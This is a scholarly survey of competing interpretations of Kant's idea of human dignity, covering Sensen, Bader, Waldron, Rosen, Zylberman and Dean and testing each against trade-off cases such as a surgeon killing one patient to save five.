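The Stoics also used the idea of a person's price. In *Everyone has a price at which he sells himself*, Merritt discusses a lesson by Epictetus, a Stoic teacher who had been a slave. A student asks whether to hold another man's chamber pot. Epictetus replies that holding it is better than a beating. When the student objects that it would be unworthy of him, Epictetus tells him that only he knows the price at which he sells himself. In this sense, people sell their own power of choice, which they degrade by caring too much about things outside it.

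Merritt argues that Kant draws on this lesson in the *Religion* (6:38–39), where he quotes a member of the English parliament who exclaimed that everyone has his price. The agent in the exchange case sells somebody else, but here the seller sells himself, as we would expect on a view that connects dignity with duties to oneself.

### Kant's uses of the word

Sensen's survey of Kant's uses of "dignity" includes the dignity of a monarch, a teacher and even mathematics. These are hard to understand as cases of absolute inner value. A king who abdicates, for example, gives up his royal dignity without becoming a less valuable human being.

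If "dignity" expresses a relation, as Sensen thinks, the context shows what something is raised above and why. A monarch is raised above his subjects because he rules them, and humanity is raised above the rest of nature because human beings are free. This reading also fits the "inner dignity" of a command of duty (4:425), since Kant mentions the command's sublimity in the same phrase.

A survey of this kind shows what Kant usually meant by a word, but he could still have used it differently in one passage. At 4:435 he writes "an inner worth, that is, dignity", which looks like a definition. Sensen answers that Kant is comparing morality with other ways of determining the will. On this reading, we should value skill and wit only if we need or enjoy them, but we should value morality unconditionally, which raises it above everything that has a price.

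This fits Kant's examples of inner worth, which are kinds of conduct. On this reading, "admits of no equivalent" means that nothing can take the place of acting morally, which does not yet imply that nothing can take the place of a particular person.

Baiasu, in *Dignity, Law and Value*, points out that Sensen could accept that dignity is a kind of worth and still hold that the moral law comes first, if "worth" means whatever the law commands us to value. Sensen instead makes the stronger claim that dignity, even in this passage, is the elevation of morality and not a kind of worth.

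That claim is hard to reconcile with a passage in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant writes that a person has "a dignity (an absolute inner worth)" by which he exacts respect from all other rational beings (6:435). Kant attributes this worth to the person, not to conduct, and it seems to be what obliges others to respect that person. Sensen replies that Kant is still talking about the capacity to be moral, and is telling us not to give up the prerogative of acting freely. The context supports Sensen, because Kant is discussing servility, which violates a duty to oneself. But a duty to oneself would not explain why Kant mentions the respect of *all other* rational beings, so this passage is better evidence for the value reading than anything at 4:434.

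### Why respect comes before dignity

Sensen's case does not depend only on the word. He also argues that no value could be the foundation of Kant's ethics. The argument, as Baiasu summarizes it, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some value in people were the reason to respect them. We would need a way to discern it, and a reason to be guided by it.
2. We cannot perceive it with our senses, as we perceive someone's height.
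3. We might discern it by feeling. But what people feel depends on their own condition, so feeling cannot support a law that holds for everyone.
4. A morality founded on such a value would therefore be heteronomous, meaning that its authority would come from outside reason.
5. So the requirement to respect people must come from reason itself, and to call something valuable is to say that reason commands us to value it.

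On this view, human beings have dignity because we should respect them, which reverses the contemporary paradigm, where dignity is the reason for respect. Sensen compares this with Kant's theory of knowledge, in which the mind brings basic principles to experience rather than finding them there. Similarly, moral agents bring the moral law to their dealings with one another.

The argument, as stated, applies to values outside the will. Korsgaard and Wood start from what a person must value in choosing anything, so Sensen treats their arguments separately. He thinks they fail to derive a duty to respect others from a value internal to one person's will.

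Sensen also has to explain 4:428–429, where Kant says that the ground of the categorical imperative is that rational nature exists as an end in itself. He takes "end in itself" here as a description, meaning that human beings are free and that external causes do not completely determine them. On this reading, freedom is the ground of the imperative because there could be no such imperative without free beings. The formula of humanity then expresses in terms of ends what the formula of universal law already commands, so it needs no support from a prior worth.

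If Sensen is right, dignity cannot justify a ban on trade-offs between people. Bader quotes Sensen's statement that dignity "is not itself a concept that carries any justificatory weight". A healthy patient's dignity therefore could not be the reason a surgeon must not kill him. If the killing is wrong, we have to show this from the categorical imperative. Sensen's reading also undermines Cummiskey's argument, which derives a duty to save as many people as possible from the value of rational nature, because on his reading Kant has no value of persons that could ground duties prior to the moral law.

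### Objections and Sensen's answers

Dieter Schönecker objects in *Bemerkungen zu Oliver Sensen, Kant on Human Dignity, Chapter 1* that a thing can be raised above others only because of a property it has in itself. In a later paper with Elke Schmidt, he compares dignity to height. One woman is taller than another only because each has a certain height. Many animals run faster than we do, but nobody thinks this puts them above us. So freedom can raise us above animals only if some standard makes freedom count, and Schönecker and Schmidt think this standard must be a value.

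The comparison works for height but not for monarchs, because a country's constitution can put a king above his subjects even if he has no more of any valuable quality than they have. Sensen can say that the moral law likewise sets the standard by which free beings rank above the rest of nature. This view requires human beings to have freedom in themselves, but it does not require freedom to be a value before the law commands anything.

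Schönecker and Schmidt raise a stronger textual objection. Kant says that relative ends, which we have because we want something, are the ground of hypothetical (conditional) imperatives (4:428), because they give us a reason to take the means. He then says that something with absolute worth could be the ground of a categorical imperative. On the obvious reading, it grounds the imperative in the same way, by giving us a reason to act, though one that holds for everyone. On Sensen's reading, freedom explains how the law could apply to us at all, which is a different kind of ground. Sensen must therefore hold that Kant changes the meaning of "ground" halfway through an explicit comparison.

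They also answer Sensen's favorite sentence, that nothing has any worth except what the law determines for it (4:436). Like Wood, they point out that Kant goes on to say the lawgiving itself has an incomparable worth, which human beings share through their autonomy. But they do not claim that this worth exists prior to or independently of the moral law. Their remaining disagreement with Sensen, who also connects dignity with autonomy, is about whether the worth of autonomous beings is a reason to respect them or only another way of saying that we must.

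Jochen Bojanowski finds a gap in the argument from heteronomy. He agrees that Kant did not think we first perceive a value in others and then infer that we ought to respect them. But it does not follow that human beings have no such value, because their worth may depend on practical reason's own knowledge of what is good, in which case the senses and feeling would not be the only ways to discern it. This seems right, and it means Sensen has refuted only one kind of value reading. Still, a worth that depends on reason's own activity could hardly be the independent foundation that Wood wants.

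Heiner Klemme accepts that dignity is not why the moral law binds us, but he denies that "end in itself" is mainly a descriptive term. He holds that dignity marks the priority of freedom and its law over the law of nature. Baiasu presents a similar doubt as a dilemma. If "end in itself" means only "free being", it cannot help us identify the moral law, because a person who acts on an immoral principle is also free. If it already includes some idea of what is valid for everyone, it is normative.

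Baiasu proposes that the moral law and moral goodness depend on each other, as the concepts of parent and child do. We may start from either, which would explain why Kant sometimes seems to start from an end and sometimes from the law. The proposal fits the *Groundwork* better than the second *Critique*, where Kant insists that the law must come first. Susan Meld Shell also avoids choosing between the two, holding that by dignity Kant means both elevation and inner worth. The neighboring phrases "raised above all price" and "inner worth" support her, but they don't settle whether the worth explains the elevation or the other way round.

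Some readers also want Sensen's account of justification to go further. Schönecker complains that, on this account, we should respect people just because we must. Sensen says that the law interests us because it is valid, and that it is valid because its source is not external to us. Baiasu doubts that this would move a hardened scoundrel. Sensen replies in the book that he is interpreting Kant, not defending him systematically. That reply is fair, and Wood makes a similar admission about his own argument.

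Bacin criticizes the traditional paradigm itself, and Sensen has accepted much of the criticism. Bacin argues that Cicero, Leo and Pico are too early to represent the tradition Kant knew. Pufendorf also used "dignity" to mean the superiority of human beings over other creatures, but he thought it mattered for what we owe to others. He considered "I am not a dog but a man as well as yourself" the most effective reply to an insult. Someone who ignores natural equality injures the person he slights by withholding what that person is due. So dignity could support rights before Kant, and it did not have to be used mainly for duties to oneself.

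Bacin adds that dignity served as a kind of secondary justification. John Locke imagined asking three people why we must keep our word. A Christian says God requires it, and a follower of Hobbes says the state will punish us otherwise. One of the "old philosophers" says breaking our word would be "below the dignity of a man". His answer presupposes a theory of virtue and human nature, but it gives a reason that people can easily grasp. Bacin thinks Kant appeals to dignity in this way in the *Metaphysics of Morals*.

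In reply, Sensen, in *Kant on Human Dignity reconsidered*, gives up the claim that the traditional paradigm always connects dignity with a duty to oneself. He also grants that writers in this tradition have often used dignity as a shorthand argument for respecting others, one that is intuitively plausible but incomplete. He keeps his main thesis that a value could not be the foundation of Kant's ethics. Geismann, in *A necessary clarification*, sides with Sensen and considers his criticism of Korsgaard, Wood and Guyer largely successful.

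In his short introduction *Human Dignity*, Sensen (2026) separately discusses how to respect people, why we should, and what dignity is. For each question, he presents the advantages and disadvantages of several interpretations of Kant and lets readers choose. The separation suits his own view, because someone who reads dignity as elevation must look elsewhere for the reason to respect people. He also discusses, in an appendix, whether respect could extend to nonhuman animals.

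### Bader on who belongs to the moral domain

Bader calls readings like Sensen's "deflationary". He agrees that dignity does not justify the moral law, but he thinks it settles which beings the law covers. The categorical imperative requires us to act only on maxims that could be laws for everyone, but it leaves open who "everyone" is. Similarly, an official told only that "everyone may vote" would not know whose votes to count. For Bader, dignity is the status of belonging to the group that the moral law's "everyone" refers to, which he calls the domain of universalization.

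Suppose a mechanic takes an old car apart because he needs its parts. Nobody asks whether the car could act on the same principle towards him. If he treats his neighbor the same way, that question arises because the neighbor is a member of the domain, and the mechanic must act on a principle that both could adopt towards each other. The maxim may be the same in both cases, and the moral difference comes from the different status of the car and the neighbor.

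The requirement applies only if both parties have dignity. A bear that kills a hiker does not violate the hiker's dignity, even though the result is the same as if a person had killed him. Bader also accepts that we may ignore the desires of nonrational animals when we universalize our maxims. People who think we owe something to animals for their own sake will count this against him.

This gives Bader his own explanation of how an end in itself can be the ground of the categorical imperative. Just as the laws of motion would not apply to anything if there were no matter, moral laws would not apply to anything if there were no beings with dignity, since nobody would be there to obey them or to be treated as they require. Unlike Schönecker and Schmidt, Bader denies that hypothetical and categorical imperatives have their grounds in the same way, because a categorical imperative does not tell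 us to take the means to an end.

He reads Kant's distinction between price and dignity as a contrast between things that have *only* a price and beings that also have dignity. Persons are useful too, and Kant speaks of the extrinsic value a person can have for his usefulness (6:434). But a hammer matters only for what we can do with it, so any hammer that does the same work is its equivalent. Persons have no equivalent because they matter apart from their usefulness. The contrast does not require persons to have more of something that hammers also have.

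Bader's account also yields duties to help, although Kant says that we must think of an end in itself only negatively (4:437). The moral law requires exceptions to principles that we could not universalize. The man who borrows money on a false promise has a rule for doing something, so an exception requires him not to do it. The prosperous man who never helps anyone has a rule against doing something, so an exception requires him to help. Bader concludes that treating people as ends is the same as not treating them merely as means, which rules out Formosa's distinction between the two.

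Bader considers the objection that we do not need dignity to fix the domain of universalization. A car cannot act on principles, so it makes no sense to ask whether it could share ours, and the domain might consist of all agents. Bader answers that there could be agents who plan and pursue goals but are incapable of acting from duty. They would be outside the domain, but the idea of universalizing a maxim does not alone seem to exclude them. If no such agents exist, dignity and agency pick out the same beings, and dignity is much less necessary for fixing the domain than Bader's argument suggests.

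### Exchange and killing

On both readings, the agent may not take an innocent person's life or freedom for money or comfort. Sensen would say that reason unconditionally commands respect for that person, whereas we value comfort because of our inclinations. Since morality is raised above inclination, no amount of comfort can make up for breaking the command. Bader would say that an agent who did this would treat a member of the moral domain as a mere thing. Comfort is an end that people happen to have, and we may pursue such ends only in ways that respect everyone in the domain.

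Elevation above inclination does not settle whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save five. She would not be killing for her own comfort, and she also has a moral reason to help the five. Sensen therefore has to rely entirely on the categorical imperative. He can use the formula of humanity, since he regards it as an expression of the same law, and on its usual reading the surgeon would be using the patient merely as a means. If someone asks why this matters more than five deaths, he has to show that the law itself, properly applied, forbids the killing, because he cannot appeal to the patient's worth.

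Bader offers slightly more, holding that ends that already exist limit the pursuit of results. The healthy patient is such an end, whereas the survival of the five is a result that the surgeon could bring about. The five also exist and have the same status, but if the surgeon refuses, she can act on the principle of saving patients by any means except killing someone who threatens nobody. Everyone could adopt that principle, including the five. Their number does not change their status, because belonging to the domain does not come in amounts. The verdict is the same if gunmen are about to murder five hostages, since the patient's status limits the surgeon's own maxims, whatever other people do.

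A defender of the transplant can reply that everyone could also adopt the principle of killing one to save five. This principle does not obviously fail Kant's test. A dead patient cannot act on any principle towards the surgeon, which suggests that the killing is not reciprocal, but the same is true of an attacker killed in self-defense. Bader needs an account of universalization that distinguishes these cases. The patient's dignity entitles her to treatment on principles that pass the test, so if the transplant principle passed, her dignity would not protect her.

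## Dignity as high rank

Sensen and Bader rely on the categorical imperative to determine what we owe someone with dignity. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, looks to the law instead. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009), he argues that dignity was once the standing of nobles and high officials and is now one high rank held by every human being. The Stoic elevation that Sensen describes is humanity's rank above the rest of nature, whereas Waldron starts from the ranks that people once held over one another. Michael Rosen, a political theorist at Harvard who commented on Waldron's lectures, agrees with much of this history but reads Kant differently.

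### One rank for everyone

A legal status is a set of rights, duties and powers that belong together because of the position someone holds. A judge, for example, has the power to decide cases and a duty to hear both sides, and the law against contempt of court protects her position. Waldron thinks human dignity is a status of this kind, which explains why human rights documents use the word in two ways. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights derives all human rights from dignity, while the Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity" as one wrong among others. On Waldron's account, the status includes many rights, some of which protect the status itself, as the law of contempt protects a judge's position.

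Some legal statuses, such as being bankrupt or a minor, are conditions anyone may be in for a time. Waldron contrasts them with *sortal* statuses, which divide people into permanent kinds, as slavery and apartheid did. He thinks modern law recognizes only one kind of human person, with a status closer to an earl's than to a peasant's. He takes the idea from the philosopher Gregory Vlastos, who compared modern society to a caste society with a single, very high caste.

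Waldron calls the extension of noble privileges to everyone an "upwards equalization of rank". One of his examples is a 1606 case in which officers stopped the Countess of Rutland's coach in London, arrested her over a debt of a thousand pounds, and held her for seven or eight days until she paid. The Court of Star Chamber ruled that nobody could arrest a countess for debt, and it punished the creditor and the officers. Commoners had no such protection then, but today nobody may go to prison merely for owing money, so every debtor has an immunity that once belonged to the nobility.

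Waldron also gives the example of chivalry, which might require captors to treat a knight with dignity, though they probably slaughtered common soldiers. The Geneva Conventions now protect common soldiers too. Under the saying that an Englishman's home is his castle, a modest house has the security of a noble's fortress. Waldron regards the vote as a peer's right to be consulted on affairs of state, although it looks less grand when millions of people have it.

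Waldron admits that some privileges should not spread at all, such as a lord's supposed right to sleep with his tenants' brides. The legal scholar Don Herzog adds that aristocratic dignity often meant behaving badly without having to answer for it. McJunkin (2015), in *Rank Among Equals*, objects to the example of the castle because the privacy of the home has long shielded men who abused their wives. Waldron can answer that we should extend only the privileges that everyone can hold without harming others. That test is sensible but is not part of the idea of rank, so he needs another principle to decide which rights the universal rank should include.

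Waldron also needs a reason to think that everyone ought to have the rank. McJunkin points out that if dignity is only a status that the law confers, human rights are social constructs. Waldron replies that respect for dignity is built into the way legal systems work. Officials expect people to understand the rules and apply them to their own conduct, rather than herding them like cattle, and anyone accused of breaking a rule gets a hearing. As McJunkin notes, this sounds very much like Kant's autonomy, so Waldron may depend on the kind of moral theory he hoped to do without.

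### Waldron on the price passage

Waldron acknowledges that his account conflicts with Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Kant's word for dignity, *Würde*, is closer in meaning to "worth" than "dignity" is, and Waldron thinks that at 4:434 it expresses a kind of value. In his view, we should protect, treasure or perhaps maximize what has value, but respect and defer to a person who has a rank. A person's worth could be the reason for her rank, but the two would still be different.

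Elsewhere Waldron does find dignity as rank in Kant. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes nobility as a dignity and says that everyone in a state has at least "the dignity of a citizen", except people who have lost it by their own crimes (6:329–330). This dignity resembles Waldron's universal rank, except that it can be lost. Kant also holds that we may not deny all respect even to a vicious man (6:463), so the dignity of a citizen cannot be the same as the dignity of humanity.

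Kant's pages on servility support Waldron better. Kant tells his readers to be no man's lackey and not to kneel even before heavenly objects (6:436), which is advice about how to carry oneself. He also writes there that a person is above any price and can measure himself against others on a footing of equality. Waldron accepts that Kant saw some connection between being above price and having high standing, but has trouble finding it.

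Waldron thinks the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson may have found it in the ethics of honor. A man of honor would not give up his independence for any material gain, so he treats it as above price. Anderson argues that Kant extended this attitude from gentlemen to all rational beings, and Waldron says that if she is right, he should reconsider his own view of the *Groundwork*. Her proposal explains well why someone should not sell himself, which was also Epictetus's subject, but explaining why nobody else may sell him takes a further step.

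Waldron's contrast between value and rank is also too sharp. Wood holds that respect is often the right response to a value. The review of Waldron's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar objection using Stephen Darwall's idea of "recognition respect", which means giving some fact about a person its proper weight in deciding how to act. That fact could be the person's worth.

### Rosen's four strands

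In *Replies to Jeremy Waldron*, Rosen (2009) agrees that a standing once held by a few people has spread to nearly everyone, but he denies that "dignity" has always been a word for rank. Thomas Aquinas defined it as "something's goodness on account of itself". Dignity in this sense was compatible with great inequality. When Bishop Bossuet preached in 1659 on the "eminent dignity" of the poor, he meant that they had a valuable place in a proper hierarchy, not that they were the equals of nobles. Pope Leo XIII wrote in 1880 that a wife must obey her husband, and that her obedience would lack neither honor nor dignity.

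Rosen's book *Dignity: Its History and Meaning* (2012) separates four strands in the word's history.

| Strand | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | A high position, and the honors due to it | A Roman senator's office |
| Inner value | The goodness something has on its own account | The place of the poor in Bossuet's hierarchy |
| Dignified bearing | Composure and self-command | A sufferer who stays calm |
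| Respectful treatment | Freedom from insult and humiliation | The rights of prisoners of war |

Rosen assigns Kant to the second strand, so he does not interpret Kant's dignity as a rank. According to Darwall's review of the book, Rosen builds on Kant's statement that only morality, and humanity insofar as it is capable of morality, has dignity (4:435). He takes this dignity to be an unconditional and incomparable value that nothing else has. The Commonweal review also lists Kant with Aquinas under this strand.

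Rosen also connects Kant with dignified bearing. The art historian Johann Joachim Winckelmann had praised an ancient sculpture of Laocoön, who faces death with composure as he tries to save his sons from sea serpents. Friedrich Schiller later distinguished grace, which belongs to people who do right without a struggle, from dignity, which belongs to people who overcome their impulses. Kant refused to associate grace with duty (*Religion*, 6:23), because duty constrains beings whose inclinations may resist it. On Rosen's reading, self-command is admirable because it shows the moral law at work in a person, so dignified bearing depends on the inner value of morality.

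Waldron cites earlier lectures in which Rosen called Kant's view a sort of Platonism. Waldron takes this to mean that we respect something within a person rather than the person herself. If so, Kant's claim that what has dignity has "no equivalent" does not by itself make any individual irreplaceable, since everyone has the same moral capacity.

Darwall doubts that such a value could be the basis of rights. He borrows Joel Feinberg's example of Nowheresville, a place where people have moral duties but nobody can claim anything as a right. Its inhabitants might all recognize a duty not to torture, but a victim would have no standing to demand that a torturer stop. A rank is a better basis for rights because it can include the authority to make demands.

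### Respect for the dead

Rosen's own theory is about the fourth strand. He opens the third chapter of *Dignity* by asking whether a good action must benefit someone. Most people would say yes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz endorsed, without arguing for it, a similar principle that he called "humanism": whatever is good or bad is so because of what it contributes to human life. Rosen thinks our duty to treat dead bodies with respect is a counterexample. Some societies bury their dead, some burn them and some leave them to vultures, but people everywhere believe they must treat a corpse with respect.

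Suppose a hiker finds the body of a stranger with no surviving family and kicks it for fun. He hurts nobody, and nobody will ever know. A humanist has to say that he does nothing wrong, or that he is wrong only because he may become callous towards the living. Rosen rejects both answers, as well as the view that things other than human lives can be good in themselves. He holds that the duty to treat the body with respect is *expressive*. In Darwall's summary, such duties require us to express respect for the moral capacity in each of us, whether or not anyone benefits.

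Darwall thinks a duty of respect that benefits no one is less unusual than Rosen suggests, since philosophers often distinguish respecting people from benefiting them. A doctor who deceives a patient for her own good may benefit her and still fail to respect her. Darwall adds that kicking a corpse may wrong the person whose body it was, in which case we do not need a duty to humanity in general to explain the wrong. His explanation seems simpler, though it requires us to accept that a person can be wronged after death.

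### Trade-offs and degrading treatment

In 2006 the German Constitutional Court considered a law that allowed the air force to shoot down airliners hijacked by terrorists. The judges held that the state may not intentionally kill the passengers and crew, even if they are doomed. Waldron calls the decision admirable and brave, and thinks it may be right. But he attributes it to Kant's idea of a worth that rules out trade-offs, and says that it leaves behind many familiar connotations of dignity. He therefore does not claim that high rank alone would protect the passengers. Yet the judges wrote that discounting the lives of doomed people denies them "the respect which is due to them", and Waldron thinks respect is what we owe to a rank.

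But a person of high rank can still have a price. In Anglo-Saxon England, a killer could pay compensation to the victim's family, and a nobleman's life cost more than a commoner's. The nobleman's rank raised his price rather than placing him above all price. If everyone became a nobleman under such a system, everyone would have a high price. So "one high rank for all" does not entail Kant's claim that persons have no equivalent.

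Rosen poses a dilemma in his published comments on Waldron, which McJunkin quotes. If violating someone's dignity means failing to express respect for her status, then either all violations of human rights are "essentially symbolic", which is hard to believe of murder, or dignity cannot be the foundation of human rights. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh accepts that it is not the foundation. In *Is human dignity the ground of human rights?*, he defines dignity as an elevated status that calls for deference. He argues that appeals to rights protect us against harm and interference, while appeals to dignity protect us against offense. Torture, for example, humiliates people, but it is also wrong because it hurts, and cats can suffer from it too.

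Waldron replies that the Countess of Rutland's rank entitled her to more than bows and titles, since it also gave her a right not to be locked up for debt. In his view, respecting a status means respecting all the rights that belong to it, which can include rights to life and liberty as well as protection against insult. This avoids the dilemma, but it makes the list of rights crucial, because a universal rank blocks a trade-off only if it includes a right against that trade-off. McJunkin complains that Waldron spends comparatively little effort on that list.

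### Ranks below and above

Some critics think a rank held by everyone is not a rank. Rosen quotes the Grand Inquisitor in Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Gondoliers*: "When everybody's somebody / nobody's anybody." The legal scholar Katherine Franke questions the idea of a rank that does not sort people, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether a status with nothing below it is a status. Waldron answers that "high status can be universalized and still remain high", and Rosen sees nothing incoherent in that.

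Critics are right that some privileges require other people to lack them. Not everyone can have the right to enter a room first, for example. But one debtor can be immune from prison without another being locked up. Waldron's best examples are of this second kind, and they are "high" in the sense that they protect people strongly. He also mentions the great chain of being, an old picture in which humans rank above animals, plants and stones. This would put something below us, but people can have strong rights against one another whether or not animals rank lower.

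The chain of being continues upwards to angels and God. Nothing in the idea of rank makes the human rank the highest, and when Waldron denies that there are different kinds of person, he limits the claim to human persons. He knows how people have misused the idea of higher kinds. In a 1907 treatise, the Oxford philosopher Hastings Rashdall wrote that the well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and Black people must eventually be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white people could live a higher life. Waldron replies that we now give everyone the consideration that Rashdall reserved for a few. This rules out higher ranks among humans, but it leaves room for a rank above them if there are ever beings with a plausible claim to it.

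A higher rank would not necessarily cancel the rights of those below it. Dukes and marquises stood above earls, yet a countess was still immune from arrest for debt. Serfs also had a place in a hierarchy, however, and it gave them little protection. How much our rank protected us would depend on the rules between ranks. Kant's own position is more secure because he bases dignity on autonomy, so a rational being much cleverer than we are would have the same dignity as we do.

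### Dignity as an entitlement

Recent relational accounts keep Waldron's connection between dignity and rights without making dignity depend on a legal system. Zylberman's *Dignity and Rights* (2025) starts from a conflict between two families of theories. Naturalists hold that people have dignity because of their nature, whether or not others recognize it, but they struggle to explain why recognition matters so much. Conventionalists can explain why it matters, because they hold that social practices create dignity, but they struggle to explain why people have dignity even where nobody recognizes it.

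Zylberman compares dignity to the solubility of salt. Salt is soluble even when dry, but it dissolves only in water. Similarly, an enslaved person already has dignity and rights, but they are fully realized only when other people recognize them. Waldron can say that a free man held in chains by mistake keeps his legal status. But if the law itself makes someone a slave, a purely legal account implies that he has no higher rank for his owner to violate. Zylberman's account implies that the owner still wrongs him from the start.

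Zylberman also argues that dignity is something a person is entitled to have others respect, not just a value to promote or an impersonal rule to observe. This resembles Darwall's view that each person has the authority to make claims on others. It explains why a wrong is done *to* someone, who may demand that it stop and may sometimes permit what would otherwise be wrong. But Zylberman asks only what kind of thing dignity is, and sets aside who has it and which duties it creates. So his account, like Waldron's, needs a further argument about what people are entitled to.

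### Exchange and killing

Waldron's account clearly forbids taking someone's freedom for money. Slavery assigns a person to a lower kind, and a universal rank rules this out however much anyone would pay. The Countess of Rutland's case is a close parallel, because the court did not let her creditor seize her body to recover a thousand pounds. But one of its reasons was that a countess presumably had land from which he could recover the debt. Today even debtors who have nothing may not be locked up, though their creditors may lose their money, so the immunity became stronger as it spread. The same rank protects a person's life from people who would profit by taking it, provided that the rank includes a right to life that, unlike an Anglo-Saxon nobleman's, has no price.

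The case of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient to save five is harder, because all six have the same rank. None of them can demand that the others give way, and rank alone does not settle whether the number of people saved matters. If dignity forbade only degrading treatment, the surgeon might try to comply by using an anesthetic, apologizing and putting up a memorial. But she would still be taking the patient's body without asking, as if the patient had no say over it.

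Waldron has a stronger reply if he asks what nobles were entitled to. It is hard to imagine a court allowing a surgeon to kill one countess to save five others. If everyone now has the same immunity, the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient. The surgeon respects the same immunity in the five by not cutting into them against their will, and it gives them no claim to another person's organs. A defender of the transplant can still ask why we should keep this immunity if a different rule would save more people of equal rank. A relational account partly answers this by giving the patient, not the surgeon, authority over the patient's body. But its defenders still have to show that this authority holds even when overriding it would save five lives.

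Rosen's idea of respectful treatment gives the surgeon another reason to refuse, since it does not depend on who benefits. Den Hartogh, however, warns against sacrificing real values to the symbols that stand for them. If the surgeon could save the five with the organs of a patient who had just died and left no instructions, most people would probably want her to operate, as long as she treated the body with care. She could treat the healthy patient with equal care, but killing that patient would still be wrong, so the wrong cannot lie only in a failure to express respect.

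## Whether dignity belongs to rational capacity or to the good will

An account of what dignity is does not settle who has it. Suppose the healthy patient in the killing case is an unrepentant murderer. Waldron would still give him the high rank that all human beings share. But Kant connects dignity with morality, which this man has rejected, so a Kantian has to explain why the surgeon may not use him to save five decent people.

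For anyone who takes dignity to be a kind of value, Bader's objection about the good will comes down to three claims:

1. Only a good will is unconditionally good (4:393).
2. Humanity has absolute worth (4:428).
3. Humanity is not the same as a good will, since some beings have the first without the second.

The three claims are inconsistent if absolute worth is unconditional goodness. Richard Dean gives up the third claim. Most other interpreters keep all three and deny that the absolute worth of humanity is the goodness that Kant reserves for a good will. They disagree about which capacity Kant means by "humanity".

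### The capacities to set ends and to act morally

Korsgaard and Wood take humanity to be the capacity to set ends. They rely on Kant's remark in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that the capacity to set an end, "any end whatsoever", distinguishes humanity from animality (6:392). A woman saving for a holiday has this capacity, and so does a thief planning a burglary.

In his review of Dean's *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory*, Frierson explains how the thief's capacity can have unconditional worth without being good. Everyone must respect it in all circumstances, so it is unconditionally an end. But it is not unconditionally good, because he can use it for evil, and others need not go along with every choice he makes. For example, we may refuse to give a murderer a gun, but we may not torture him until he gives up his plan. Frierson describes a wholly good will as one whose choices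 are always consistent with respect for everyone's capacity to choose. If he is right, we must know that this capacity calls for respect before we can say what a good will is.

This removes the contradiction, but 6:434–435 suggests that the capacity to set ends is the wrong basis for dignity. Kant writes that a human being, as part of nature, has an ordinary value like the other animals. Understanding and the ability to set ends give him only an outer value for his usefulness, which is a price. For instance, an employer may pay more for a clerk who can plan his own work. A human being is above all price only as a person, the subject of a morally practical reason.

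Wood can accept this passage, because he attributes dignity to the capacity for morality and thinks that any being with this capacity can also set ends, and vice versa. Korsgaard has more trouble with it, since her regress argument starts from our power to choose ends of any kind. Kumar reports a further objection that Sensen raises against Wood. Wood says that we esteem our reason in setting ends, but Kant observes that people who use reason to pursue happiness often come to hate it, because it gets in their way. This objection is weaker, because Wood's claim is about what such people presuppose when they act, and they may presuppose it whatever they feel.

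Bader, like Allison, Timmermann and Herman, locates dignity in the capacity for morality. Dean, in *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*, says this capacity has three parts in human beings: the power to give ourselves moral principles, the power to choose, and a feeling of respect for the moral law that can counteract our other desires (5:73–79). People can have the capacity without using it, so a swindler who could have told the truth has it as much as an honest man does. But a being that can reason may lack it. Bader quotes a note in the *Religion* (6:26) where Kant says that a being might have reason and still be unable to act on reason alone.

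The wording at 4:435, "humanity insofar as it is capable of morality", seems to settle the matter in favor of this reading, but Dean disagrees in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*. He points out that "capable", like the German *fähig*, often refers to a demonstrated ability. A capable surgeon, for example, is one who operates well, not one who might learn to. He adds that Kant praises people who act on moral principles in the surrounding sentences, and then asks what entitles *virtue* to its high claims. Finally, he argues that if the mere capacity already had the highest worth, nobody would have a reason to realize it.

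That last argument assumes that people should act morally in order to increase their worth. On Kant's view, a debtor should repay his debt because the moral law requires it, whether or not repaying makes him worth more. Dean's point about the context is better, but it must be weighed against 4:440, where Kant says that the dignity of humanity consists in the capacity for universal lawgiving. Kumar objects that the capacity reading ignores half the sentence at 4:435, where Kant says that morality itself has dignity too. Bader can reply that beings who are capable of morality share in its dignity.

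### Dean's identification of humanity with a good will

Dean uses "good will" to mean a will that gives moral considerations priority over self-interest. Someone with this commitment can still act badly at times, so Dean says in his dissertation, *What We Should Treat as an End in Itself*, that a good will is "not so rare among humans".

To show that humanity is a good will, Dean argues that being an end in itself is the same as being good without qualification. An end in itself has value for every agent, whatever she wants. People pursue different objects only because their psychologies differ. If we ignore those differences, reason requires everyone to value the same thing in all circumstances, and something valuable in all circumstances is good without qualification.

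Dean also argues in the other direction. If something is good in all circumstances, its value cannot depend on inclination, because circumstances could arise in which nobody had that inclination. Everyone therefore has reason to value it whatever their inclinations, which makes it an end in itself. Since only a good will is good without qualification, and only humanity is an end in itself, Dean concludes that the two are identical.

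Joshua Glasgow accepts the second argument and rejects the first. According to Dean, Glasgow distinguishes goodness from *moral status*. Something is good if we want to preserve it, promote it or otherwise bring it about, whereas something with moral status already exists and requires us to act in certain ways. Glasgow counts both as kinds of value. The swindler's rational capacity can therefore have a value that everyone must recognize in all circumstances without being good in any of them. Glasgow's main evidence is 4:437, where Kant says that we must not think of an end in itself as an end to produce.

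Dean replies that Kant never draws this distinction. Kant uses the same word, *Wert*, for the absolute worth of a good will and for that of an end in itself. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he writes that only a good will can give a human being's existence an absolute worth (5:443). Dean also argues that the theory of value in the *Critique of Practical Reason* leaves no room for moral status as a separate kind of value. He holds that humanity can be something to bring about, since Kant often says that we should strive towards an ideal of humanity. In his view, the passage at 4:437 only contrasts the end in itself with the ordinary ends people happen to have.

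The passage from the *Critique of Judgment* is the best evidence here. The appeal to the second *Critique* is less helpful, because Bader uses the same theory to deny that humanity can be good at all. As for the ideal, a duty to become a better human being does not imply that only people who accept that duty are ends in themselves. Denis, in *Humanity, Obligation, and the Good Will* (2010), notes that most of the passages Dean cites could mean either that humanity is an ideal or that there is an ideal *of* humanity, a perfected form of something everyone already has.

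Denis's main argument starts from Kant's claim that a person's own humanity places her under moral obligations. Wrongdoers have such obligations too, so they must have humanity, although they lack a good will.

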